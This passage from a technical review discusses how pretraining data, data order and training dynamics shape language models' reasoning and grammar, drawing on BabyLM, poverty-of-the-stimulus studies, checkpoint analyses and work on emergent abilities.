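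A model that began with the even mixture and then moved to text did almost as well on reasoning, at 8.2% above the text-only model, and it was the best on world knowledge. The order of the data therefore seems to matter, but early code may not be the only reason, since both of the better models also finished on text, the form of the benchmark questions.

Code also helped at the end of pretraining. Developers often finish pretraining with a short stage of high-quality data, called a cooldown. A 40-billion-token cooldown with 20% code raised reasoning scores by 3.6% compared with no cooldown, while one without code did not raise them. The added code helped even though this model had already trained on a lot of code.

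Code is only a rough substitute for worked examples of reasoning, which may work best at a different point in training. Jiang and colleagues put abstract procedures first because a model that already knows many facts and associations may use them as shortcuts instead of learning the procedures. But a model may forget early examples, and a few thousand near the end of training could affect its answers more than the same number scattered through a trillion tokens.

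A fair comparison would give every model the same worked examples the same number of times and vary only the stage of training at which they appear. It would also need to test the models on new kinds of problem. Otherwise, a model that had recently practised the format of the examples would have an advantage over one that had learned more from them earlier.

### Why steps help when the data are local

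Writing out steps can improve a model's answer even though it gives the model no new information about the world. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) argues that it helps because training data are local. A document usually covers a few closely related things, and different documents overlap. Pages about France name its capital, and pages about Paris describe its climate, but pages about France seldom describe the climate of Paris. A model asked about the climate of France's capital can connect the two facts by first writing that the capital is Paris.

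The argument also applies to probabilities. Suppose that A means a house is old, B means it has thick stone walls, and C means it stays cool in summer. Local histories mention A and B together, and building guides mention B and C together, but no document mentions A and C. From these documents, a model could learn the following invented figures:

P(B|A) = 0.9, P(C|B) = 0.8 and P(C|not B) = 0.1

If a house's age makes no further difference once its walls are known, the model can calculate

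P(C|A) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

A learner that doesn't reason through B has no evidence about how A affects C, so it can only use the overall rate of C. If 20% of all houses have thick stone walls, the overall rate of staying cool is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. The learner would estimate that an old house has a 24% chance of staying cool, although its data imply 73%.

Locality, unlike burstiness, concerns which different items occur together. Prystawski and colleagues prove that when a learner sees only neighbouring pairs from a simple chain of variables, its estimates are less biased if it goes through the intermediate variables than if it predicts directly.

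They then trained small transformers on samples from artificial networks of 100 variables, each with a value of 0 or 1. Each training sample listed the values of one variable and others close to it in the network. For 25 pairs of strongly related variables, the researchers never put both variables in the same sample. At test time, the model received the value of one variable in such a pair and had to predict the value of the other, either immediately or after generating values for other variables.

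Generating intermediate variables made the predictions much more accurate, and the model did about as well when it chose the variables itself as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones. Irrelevant variables did not help. Generating intermediate variables made little difference to models trained on samples with nearly all the variables. It also did not help when the samples grouped variables that had little effect on one another, because the model had no reliable links to combine. When two related variables had appeared together in local samples, the model could already predict one from the other almost perfectly without intermediate steps.

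A model trained on local data made accurate predictions after about 120 million tokens when it generated intermediate steps. A model that predicted directly needed more than three times as much training to do as well, even though its samples contained nearly all the variables and it had seen the test pairs together. Generating intermediate steps took more computation per answer, because the researchers averaged over ten generated chains.

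When predicting directly, models trained on the wrong groups of variables stayed close to the overall rate, with a mean squared difference of 0.02 to 0.03. For models trained on properly local samples, the difference was about 0.12, so they had apparently learned something about the missing pairs without writing any steps. Their direct predictions were still less accurate than the ones they made with steps.

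The experiment also made reasoning easier than it is in ordinary text. Prystawski and colleagues selected networks with strong links between distant variables, since a chain of weak links would hardly change the prediction. Every training sample was a list of variables and values, so the model could reason by continuing in the same format. People often leave out steps they consider obvious, and a model trained on their writing may know each link without having learned to write it down.

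## How much language, and which sentences, a network needs to learn grammar

People also rarely state the rules of grammar when they use language. Children work these rules out from what they hear, and language models from text, usually with far more language to learn from. According to BabyLM, a yearly competition for learning from limited text, the model Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion words, more than 10,000 times as many as a 13-year-old has heard. Whether learning grammar requires that much text bears on an old debate about what children must know before they start learning language.

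### The poverty of the stimulus

An English speaker can turn "The man will leave" into a question by moving "will" to the front. A child who hears only short sentences could conclude that the first auxiliary verb moves, or that the main clause's auxiliary moves. These rules give different results for "The man who did read the book will leave". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Will the man who did read the book leave?" Moving the first one gives "Did the man who read the book will leave?", which is ungrammatical.

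Noam Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus rests on cases like this. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models*, set it out roughly as follows:

1. A child has to find the right rule among several candidates.
2. What the child hears is too sparse and ambiguous to rule out most of the others.
3. Children reliably find the right rule anyway.
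4. It is hard to see how a general learning procedure could do this from the same input.
5. Children must therefore have built-in biases that are specific to language.

The second premise depends on how many sentences children hear that decide between the two question rules. Legate and Yang (2002), whom the paper cites, put these at less than 0.1% of what adults say to children. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues found 0.22% in their own corpus. But a child who hears 30 million words in six-word sentences hears five million sentences, and 0.1% of those is 5,000. The rarity of these sentences alone therefore doesn't establish that children hear too few of them to learn the rule.

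Only experiments with children can support the third premise. In one experiment that the paper cites, children between about three and four and a half got such questions right 38% of the time, and older children, up to almost six, got them right 80% of the time.

Results from neural networks are relevant to the second and fourth premises. A transformer starts with random weights and no explicit grammar. If it learns the right rule from about as much language as a child receives, then some learner can acquire the rule from that input without built-in grammar, although children might still use built-in grammar themselves. A failure would show less, because another network might succeed and because children also see their surroundings and get replies when they speak. A transformer is not free of bias either, since its design may favour some kinds of rule over others.

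### Ten million or a hundred million words

BabyLM's Strict-Small track allows 10 million words of training text, and its Strict track allows 100 million. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues cite estimates that children hear between 6 and 60 million words by the age of five, and they treat 100 million words as the amount a young adolescent has experienced. Under the current rules, described in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), a model may train on its corpus about ten times, so the Strict track allows a billion words in total, counting repetitions. The official corpus contains conversations with children, adult dialogue, film subtitles, children's books and a simplified Wikipedia.

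The amount of training text in the competition is closer to what a child hears than the content is, because participants may substitute their own text. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, calculate that only about 10% of the 2024 winner's training text was speech to children. One of the 2025 winners used none. Bazin and colleagues also object to training on the same text repeatedly, since a child hears each sentence once.

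The main grammar test is BLiMP, which has 67 types of minimal pair. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". The model only has to assign the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Bazin and colleagues report the objection that people can judge a sentence without seeing its counterpart. A model might also assign a higher probability to "this sketch" because "this" rarely precedes a plural noun, without any wider knowledge of grammar.

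Most winners of the BabyLM Challenge changed the network or its training task. The 2023 winner let each layer draw on all the earlier ones, and the 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, combined next-token prediction with filling in hidden words. Many participants have tried curriculum learning, usually by presenting easy text first, but hand-designed orders have not helped consistently. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, gave the 2025 awards for language tasks to two models that also learned by filling in hidden words. One was a diffusion model, and the other mostly hid the words it predicted least accurately. In the 100-million-word track, the winner averaged 58.4 on these tasks, while the best version of GPT-BERT that the organisers trained for comparison averaged 63.0. In the smaller track, the winner beat GPT-BERT by 58.3 to 57.3.

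The 2026 workshop takes place in late October, so its only results so far are leaderboard standings. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score in the 100-million-word track was 80.75% in early May. On separate tests, the best models scored 81.7% for Dutch and 78.6% for Chinese, with 50 million words of the tested language in their training data. For the 10-million-word track, *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading entries in September and found BLiMP scores between 67% and 73%. The team's own model, developed with an automated research system, had the highest overall score.

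Grammar, as BLiMP measures it, seems to need comparatively little text. Charpentier and colleagues found that some of the 2025 models were about as good at it as a Llama model with 70 billion weights, but worse on tests of language understanding. Knowledge of the world improves much more slowly. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the best model in the 100-million-word track scored 59.5% on EWoK, a test of elementary world knowledge on which guessing gives 50%. On everyday physical reasoning, the ten leading models in the smaller track scored between 36% and 41%, where guessing gives 37.5%. Models trained on 100 million words are also much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the usual conventions of conversation.

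The models also largely lack in-context learning. The organisers tried to replace fine-tuning with prompts and concluded that the models had been trained on too little data for this to work. They point out that induction heads normally form after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. But the heads need fewer tokens when batches are small, and the organisers trained their GPT-2 baseline on batches of only 16 sequences of 512 tokens. If the formula for when the heads start to form holds for batches this small, they should start to form after only about 35 million tokens, so a lack of induction heads may not be why prompting failed.

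### Grammar without the decisive sentences

A good average on BLiMP doesn't settle the argument about children, because many of its pairs test rules for which evidence is plentiful. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues tested four rules for which linguists consider the evidence poor. The first is the question rule. The second, binding, determines who a word like "herself" can refer to. In "The boy said the girl likes herself", for example, "himself" would be wrong. The third, island constraints, limits what one can ask about. "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is fine, but "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not. The fourth governs when "want to" can become "wanna". "When do you wanna laugh?" is acceptable, but "Who do you wanna laugh?" is not.

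They built corpora that were about three quarters transcribed speech and removed the sentences that directly support these rules. For comparison, they made corpora with the same number of sentences in which such sentences occurred at their natural rate. They also trained a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of what followed the previous four words or fewer. These are the accuracies on minimal pairs:

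| Rule | 5-gram, 50 million words, removed | Transformer, 50 million, removed | Transformer, 50 million, included | Transformer, 100 million, included | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 61.4% | 72.2% | 76.2% | 81.5% | 95.1% |
| Questions | 56.9% | 53.8% | 54.1% | 51.9% | 78.7% |
| Binding | 43.1% | 65.1% | 62.1% | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| "Wanna" | 74.6% | 84.9% | 75.2% | 92.1% | 43.6% |

GPT-2 trained on 40 gigabytes of mostly written text, or very roughly seven billion words. It probably did badly on "wanna" because people rarely write it.

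Removing the decisive sentences made no consistent difference, so the transformers learned whatever they knew about these rules mostly from other sentences. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues take the above-chance scores as evidence that child-sized input can support such rules without innate constraints. This is reasonable for binding, where the 5-gram model did worse than guessing, but not convincing for questions. There, the 5-gram model did slightly better than the transformer even though it cannot represent clauses, and the transformer's score fell to about chance when it was trained on 100 million words. The networks therefore failed to learn the rule for questions, the textbook example of the poverty of the stimulus, from a childhood's worth of text.

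The result for islands also depends on the test. The paper cites Chang and colleagues (2025), who used a stricter test and found that models trained on 10 to 100 million words failed to learn two of the paper's three kinds of island.

Children seem to need less input. They reach 89% on binding at around age six, whereas the transformer reached only 73% after 100 million words. But these percentages are not directly comparable, because the children acted out sentences or answered questions, while the transformer was tested by comparing probabilities. Adding biases to the network did not reliably close the gap. A transformer whose attention followed the grammatical structure of sentences did better on broad grammar tests, but its gains on these four rules were smaller and less consistent.

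### Which sentences carry the learning

Sentences that contain a construction are direct evidence for it, while other sentences that help a learner work out the rule are indirect evidence. Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) introduced filtered-corpus training to test how much a network can learn from indirect evidence. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they removed the direct evidence from a Wikipedia corpus, trained a new model on what remained and tested it on the corresponding BLiMP pairs. For example, a model might have to choose the right verb for a subject with a prepositional phrase attached, such as "the keys to the cabinet", after never seeing a subject of that kind in training.

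*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports that filtering constructions out of the training data had little effect on grammatical judgements in either type of network tested. Some filters removed a construction only where it occurred with words from the test, so the model had to extend a rule to new words, which is easier than inferring a construction absent from its training data.

In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024), Misra and Mahowald trained networks on a corpus about the size of what a human learns from, both intact and with every phrase like "a beautiful five days" removed. Such phrases are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Even the networks trained without them preferred the correct form to versions with the words in the wrong order. Removing other phrases as well suggested that the networks had learned from phrases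 such as "a few days", in which "a" also precedes a plural noun.

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which constructions might help before removing them. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* instead used influence functions to search for helpful sentences. For each of Patil and colleagues' 15 phenomena, it ranked the 2.4 million sentences in the corpus by their influence on BLiMP pairs. It then set aside the direct evidence and removed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus. The control removed random sentences of the same length with similarly common words.

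After retraining, accuracy on fresh pairs fell further than in the control for every phenomenon and in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences chosen for a different phenomenon typically lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, so the method did not simply find sentences that help with grammar in general.

The influential sentences often shared part of the structure under test. One BLiMP pair tests whether "themselves" or "itself" should follow "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate". One influential sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a plural subject and a matching reflexive but no relative clause between them. Once a network has learned from many such sentences that reflexives agree with their subjects, the only other thing it has to learn is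 how to find the subject of a longer sentence.

For five phenomena, the study also removed 60,000 sentences of direct evidence, which lowered accuracy less than removing indirect evidence did. Direct evidence may still be just as useful, because these sentences were chosen at random, while the indirect ones were the most influential. The largest losses also tended to occur where the models had barely learned the rule. On one type of question, they scored only 31% before any removal, so a further fall hardly shows that they lost the rule. The same templates generated the pairs used for ranking and for testing, and some sentences may have taught the model to handle the templates.

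### Sight and conversation

Text leaves out most of a child's experience, so networks might need fewer words if they were also trained on images. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera worn by one young child, along with transcripts of what people said. They report that it matched a word to the right picture out of four about 62% of the time. So it had learned to link many words to things from a small part of one child's experience, but the test did not measure grammar.

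BabyLM's attempts to use images have not reduced the number of words needed. The organisers trained an image-and-text model, Flamingo, on 50 million words of ordinary text and 50 million words of captions with pictures. It averaged 55.8 on the language tasks in 2025, compared with 55.4 for GPT-2 trained on 100 million words of text. The difference is small, and the two models also differ in design. No competition entry beat the organisers' image-and-text models in 2024 or 2025, though there was only one image-and-text entry in 2025. A workshop paper by Ganescu and colleagues beat them with a network that adjusts how much it uses the image for each word. The paper suggests that the fixed image representations supplied by the organisers may limit performance. Captioned pictures are also a poor substitute for a child's view of the things people are talking about. Sight cannot be necessary for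 learning language, since blind children learn it.

Interaction with other models has helped little so far. In the winning entry of BabyLM's 2025 interaction track, a small model continued stories, a Llama model scored them for coherence, readability and creativity, and the small model trained on the scores as rewards. It averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, barely above the 54.1 of the organisers' interactive baseline. Choshen and colleagues report that no interactive model beat those trained only on text, and in 2026 the organisers merged the image and interaction tracks into the main ones. Even a success would have been hard to interpret, because the Llama model had learned from an enormous amount of text, and its scores could pass on some of that knowledge while adding few words to the small model's training data.

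### Impossible languages

Chomsky has also argued that language models reveal nothing about human language because they would learn impossible languages just as well. Impossible languages have rules that no human language has, such as placing a word by counting positions in the sentence. If he is right, a network's success with English does not show that it learns as people do.

In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini and colleagues (2024) compared how easily GPT-2 learns English and altered versions of English, training several models on each version. Some versions shuffled the words at random, while others followed regular but unnatural rules. GPT-2 learned ordinary English more easily than the altered versions. Futrell and Mahowald later cited this and similar work as evidence that transformers have biases that match human language.

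The random versions are weak evidence for this. Five different words can be ordered in 120 ways, so randomly shuffling a five-word sentence can add up to log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits of information that no learner could predict. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) makes this objection in a reply to Futrell and Mahowald, arguing that the difficult languages are simply more complex or random and that networks easily learned several other impossible languages. On this view, each of those successes is evidence against language models as models of human learning.

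*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) extended the test to more languages and more ways of altering them. It compared each language with its altered versions and also tested whether GPT-2 separates natural languages as a group from impossible ones. If GPT-2 learned altered Italian more easily than ordinary Finnish, for example, its learning curves would not show which of the two is a possible human language, even if it learned ordinary Italian most easily of all. The paper concludes that GPT-2 usually learns a language and its altered version about equally easily and does not separate natural languages from impossible ones.

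A newer result points the other way. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) trained a small GPT-2 on natural text, on reversed text and on text with a negation rule based on odd and even numbers. The final losses were 0.83, 1.81 and 1.63, respectively. The reversed text is the most informative case because reversing a sentence adds no randomness. An ideal predictor would have the same average loss in both directions, so the difference must come from how the network learns or how the tokenizer splits the text. But there was only one run for each version. If the loss is the usual average per token, 0.83 corresponds to a perplexity of only 2.3, compared with about 14 for much larger models on web text, so either the training text was unusually predictable or the network had memorised much of it.

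If transformers learn unnatural rules as easily as natural ones, this would strengthen the case against the fourth premise of Chomsky's argument, because they would have learned whatever grammar they did from child-sized input without a hidden preference for human-like rules. But the way transformers learn would then not explain why human languages lack unnatural rules, while innate constraints could.

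## When capabilities appear during training, and in what order

Most of the experiments on grammar compared finished networks that had trained on different text. Researchers can also test a single network repeatedly while it trains. If one ability regularly appears after another, the earlier one may be a step towards the later one. If an ability appears at the same point whichever corpus a network trains on, it probably comes from something that all the corpora contain.

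### Checkpoints and probes

To follow a network's development, researchers save checkpoints and run the same tests on each one. Some tests use only the network's answers, while others measure its internal activity, such as how much attention each head gives to a particular earlier token.

Few research groups can afford to train large models and store hundreds of copies, so many use public checkpoints. The Pythia family has ten models, ranging from 14 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Each model has 154 checkpoints, closely spaced at the start and then 1,000 training steps (about two billion tokens) apart. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues added 45 runs by retraining the five smallest sizes with nine new seeds each. The OLMo 2 models, which Nadkarni and colleagues used for their data ablations, also have public checkpoints.

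A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. To test whether a network distinguishes nouns from verbs, for example, a researcher collects the activations for thousands of labelled words, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. High accuracy means that a simple classifier can extract the information from the activations, but the network may not use it. Van der Wal and colleagues found that around step 1,000 the activations already held much more linguistic information than before training, but the models still did badly on a test of gender agreement. To establish that a network uses some information, a researcher has to change it inside the network and see whether the output changes.

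A probe can also learn the task by itself. Even an untrained network has different activations for "dog" and "run", so a probe could memorise that the first is a noun and the second a verb. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a control in which every word gets a random label and a second probe has to learn these labels. If the first probe scores 95% on parts of speech and the second scores 90% on random labels, most of the first probe's success could be memorisation. If the second scored only 40%, the 95% would be much more informative. Van der Wal and colleagues instead penalised complicated probes and compared the results with probes on untrained networks.

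### Word statistics first, then copying, then harder tasks

Networks start by learning how common words are. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared the predictions of over 1,400 checkpoints with n-gram probabilities. An n-gram probability is the chance that a word follows the previous n − 1 words, estimated from counts in the training text. The predictions first resembled the frequencies of single words, then those of word pairs, and then those of longer sequences of up to five words.

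The same progression appeared in models of all sizes, on two corpora and in two designs without standard attention, Mamba and RWKV. When Michaelov and colleagues trained these designs and a transformer on the same text in the same order, the models' predictions correlated at 0.93 or more from step 80 onwards. Word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the context explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. This percentage can be high even if a model has learned a lot of grammar and reasoning, because many words in a text are easy to predict from their neighbours, and a capability that affects only a few words barely changes the total.

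In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) studied the activations of two Pythia models at 32 training checkpoints. They used a crosscoder, which breaks the activations from all the checkpoints into one shared set of features and measures how strong each feature is at each checkpoint. A feature might respond to plural nouns, for instance. Most features that weren't already present in the randomly initialized network began to form around step 1,000. By then the loss had fallen close to what a model could achieve using only the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs.

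More complex features tended to peak later in training, but the correlation was only 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation, and a language model rated the complexity. Sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are" give a clearer example. Features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk", and a network needs these later features to connect "are" with "teachers".

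The step at which a capability seems to appear depends on what researchers measure. Ge and colleagues examined one middle layer and found that features responding to repeated pairs of tokens mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Induction heads usually form much earlier, so the network may already have been copying in other layers.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked at behaviour instead. They gave 91 simple tasks to about 20 checkpoints each of ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights. The tasks generally became solvable in this order:

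| Kind of task | Example |
|---|---|
| Copying | gTpigTHK → gTpigTHK |
| Changing case | b → B |
| Changing the form of a word | run → running |
| Translation | hello → bonjour |
| Several operations in a row | 3 + 4, then multiply by 2 → 14 |

For each model, Liu and colleagues ordered the tasks by the first checkpoint with at least 80% accuracy, then compared the orders for all 45 pairs of models. The rank correlation averaged 0.81, where 1 means identical orders. Crystal, whose training data contained a lot of code, and Amber, which trained mainly on ordinary language, had a correlation of 0.87. The order therefore seems to depend little on the exact mixture of text.

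The average correlation of 0.81 probably overstates how closely the models' learning orders agree. Liu and colleagues ranked all the tasks a model never learned as tied for last, and scores on most word-reversal tasks stayed near zero throughout. If two models failed on the same 10 of the 91 tasks and learned the other 81 in unrelated orders, the correlation would still be about 0.3. When the researchers instead counted a task as learned once a model reached a fixed share of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. They argue that this measure is misleading because a weak model can reach half of its best score when it can still barely do the task.

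They also tested whether models learn the parts of a task before the whole. For example, giving a word's "-ing" form in capitals combines two simpler tasks. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task appeared no earlier than either of its parts. But the scoring alone would tend to produce this order. If a model gets each of two steps right 85% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets both right only 72% of the time, so the combined task misses the 80% threshold. The three cases in which the combined task came before both parts all involved finding a first letter. The separate test of that skill apparently used whole sentences, while the combined tasks used single words, so the separate test may have been harder than the combined tasks.

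### How much differs between seeds

Van der Wal and colleagues found that average accuracy and the results of their probes followed similar paths for nearly all seeds. The linguistic information in the activations mostly levelled off by step 10,000, or about 20 billion tokens. The exceptions were two of the 50 runs, both at the largest model size, in which loss spiked and performance dropped suddenly.

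Agreement on individual answers was much weaker. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between models of the same size with different seeds reached about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. Two models with the same accuracy at the end of training therefore often succeeded on different questions. Agreement may have peaked early because the models all began by favouring the same wrong answers.

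### Jumps that come from the scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On that definition, nobody could predict the ability by extrapolating from smaller models' results. The paper included eight tasks on which only models above a certain size did better than chance. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Their argument applies equally to jumps during training.

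Suppose that an answer consists of ten tokens and counts as right only if every token is right. If the model's errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is the accuracy per token raised to the tenth power:

| Accuracy per token | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

As per-token accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, the model still fails nearly every question. As it rises from 80% to 95%, the share of fully correct answers goes from 11% to 60%. Someone who saw only the second column would think the ability had appeared suddenly. In practice, errors are often not independent, because one wrong token can lead to others. If the errors cluster in the same few answers, more answers are fully correct and the curve is less steep.

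All-or-nothing scoring is still reasonable for many purposes, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. The reply mainly undermines the claim that these jumps are unpredictable, because a developer could extrapolate the accuracy per token to predict when whole answers will start to be right. It also doesn't explain every jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Schaeffer and colleagues themselves found that 8% of the test sets with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, still had them under continuous scoring.

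### Jumps that remain

Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that could mostly do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. They also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a measure that changes smoothly as the predictions change. The two groups still appeared, so they were not caused by marking each answer as entirely right or wrong.

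If networks fall into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group, scores can appear to jump with size even when the share of successful networks grows gradually. Suppose that 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% of networks succeed at four increasing sizes, and that successful networks score 90% and the others 5%. The average score then rises steadily, from 13.5% to 30.5%, 56% and 81.5%. But a researcher who trains one network per size will most likely get 5%, 5%, 90% and 90%. In the experiment, the share of successful networks also rose gradually over most of the range, although none succeeded below a minimum size.

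The same study tested how data affect the odds, using the English question rule from the poverty-of-the-stimulus debate. The questions in the training text fitted both the correct rule and the wrong one, which moves the first auxiliary verb. Among the other sentences, those with a clause inside the subject, like "The man who did read the book will leave", favoured the correct rule, and those with the clause at the end favoured the wrong one. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 networks on each mixture of these two types. When 10% of these sentences favoured the correct rule, some networks scored 80% to 100% on questions that distinguish the rules and others scored close to zero. Even when all of them favoured the correct rule, a few networks learned the wrong one.

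In this experiment, the data changed the probability that a network would acquire the capability. Data ablations with only one run per condition can miss or reverse this kind of effect. Suppose removing some text lowers the chance of success from 80% to 40%. A researcher who trains one network with the text and one without it has only a 48% chance (0.8 × 0.6) of seeing the expected result, in which only the network trained with the text succeeds. In 44% of cases both succeed or both fail, and in the remaining 8% only the network trained without the text succeeds.

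Zhao and colleagues found two groups in a language model as well. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion weights, to random values. They then retrained the model 80 times on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. With 5% questions, nearly every copy failed to give answers in the right format. With 10%, some learned the format and others didn't, and with more than 20%, all of them did. But the rest of the model kept its original training, so the experiment mainly tests how easily a model relearns a format.

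*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary pretraining with the PolyPythias checkpoints. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. All ten networks with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned it, but at different points in training. Some smaller networks never learned it. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next, as several attention heads changed from spreading their attention evenly to focusing on particular tokens. Later checkpoints are two billion tokens apart, so the rise could have taken hundreds of training steps.

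### Why attention can change abruptly

Baherwani and colleagues also trained small transformers on an artificial task with a known solution. Each sequence consisted of 16 random binary digits followed by 16 digits computed from them. Each computed digit depended on three of the random digits, and was 1 if an odd number of those three were 1 and 0 otherwise. The network had to learn which three mattered for each computed digit, out of 560 possible sets.

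In this task, having two of the three digits doesn't help the network predict the answer, which is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 if the third is random. The loss therefore stayed flat for long stretches and dropped each time the network found the digits for one position. When the researchers pushed the network's attention towards the right digits, it learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once.

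The properties of the data determined how hard the right digits were to find. With 32 starting digits instead of 16, the networks still learned if each answer depended on very few digits or on nearly all of them, but not if it depended on an intermediate number. In a second task, based on cellular automata, the loss fell abruptly instead of smoothly when the sequences were longer. Testing whether language behaves the same way is harder, because nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for a real sentence.

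The order in which the networks solved the 16 positions varied from seed to seed. All the positions were equally hard, so the order could depend on chance. Liu and colleagues' tasks range from copying to multi-step arithmetic, and such large differences in difficulty could keep the order stable even if the exact timing is random.

### From timing to cause

A trajectory can't show that one change caused another, because a network improves in many ways at once. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, Pythia models get better at predicting text, form induction heads and encode more linguistic information, so measures of these changes will almost always rise together. An earlier ability also isn't necessarily a prerequisite for a later one. A network may learn to close brackets before it learns French because brackets are easier.

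The training set-up can also make timing look more universal than it is. The PolyPythias activations changed fastest around step 2,000, when the size of the weight updates reached its scheduled maximum. Every run used the same schedule, which may explain some of the agreement in timing across seeds and model sizes.

Interventions provide stronger evidence. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns from the first checkpoint that solved a given prompt and imposed them on the previous checkpoint. Changing just the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. The earlier network could already use the right tokens but mainly failed to attend to them. However, the imposed patterns came from a network that had solved the same prompt, so they contained some information about the answer. The researchers also chose the heads by their effect on that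 prompt, which makes the recovery look larger than it would on new prompts.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, intervened in the training of BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words. Some of BERT's heads come to attend to grammatically connected words. In "She wrote long letters", for example, one head might connect "letters" with "wrote" and another might connect it with "long". In three runs, this syntactic attention appeared within a brief window, as the loss fell steeply. Accuracy on BLiMP, the test with pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, began to rise soon afterwards. These jumps also appeared on continuous measures.

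The order suggested that syntactic attention leads to grammatical ability, but across seeds, networks with more of it were no better at grammar. Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss:

loss = usual loss + λ × Σ (strongest attention between two grammatically connected words)

The sum covers all connected pairs in the text. A positive λ penalises syntactic attention, and a negative λ rewards it. Penalising it throughout training prevented the sudden rise in grammatical ability and made the network worse at filling in words. So BERT seems to need syntactic attention to learn grammar, although the penalty also makes it harder to use connected words for any other purpose, which could account for some of the damage. Rewarding syntactic attention throughout training helped early on but made the final network worse.

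This experiment tests more than switching off heads in a finished network would. A finished network may depend on a head because its other parts developed around it, even if a network that never had the head would have learned the task another way. Because the penalty applied from the start, BERT could learn an alternative. It did learn another strategy that lowered the loss early in training, but that strategy did not give it the same grammatical abilities.

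Penalising syntactic attention for only the first 3,000 steps improved the network for some time afterwards, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Chen and colleagues think that syntactic attention competes with the other strategy, and that a short delay lets the network learn both. Networks did worst when the penalty ended around step 6,000, while they were learning the other strategy.

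### Changing the order of the data

Training on the same data in a different order tests more directly whether order matters. Each new PolyPythias seed also reorders the data, and average performance differs little between seeds, so random reordering seems to have little effect on it. The timing of repetitive text also made little difference to induction heads in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*.

Deliberately ordering the training data might have more effect. In 1993, Jeffrey Elman trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in artificial English sentences, many of which had relative clauses. The network failed when he trained it on the full mixture from the start, but succeeded when he began with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones. It also succeeded on the full mixture when he restricted its memory at first and then extended it. He concluded that starting small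 can be essential for learning complex structure. Rohde and Plaut repeated the comparison in 1999 and found that networks learned as well or better when they trained on the full language from the start.

Later studies also found little general benefit from putting easy examples first. *When Do Curricula Work?* (2021) found that this did about as well as random order on standard image datasets, though it helped when training was short or the labels contained errors. The easy-to-hard orders tried in the BabyLM challenge up to 2025 brought no consistent gains.

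One possible reason is that networks tend to learn simple tasks before complex ones even when the data isn't sorted by difficulty. The models in the study by Liu and colleagues mostly did so with unsorted data. The paper also cites work from 2025 in which models trained on randomly ordered data acquired mathematical skills in roughly the order of a school curriculum. If a network learns little from hard sentences until it can handle easy ones, holding the hard ones back mainly avoids some wasted training steps.

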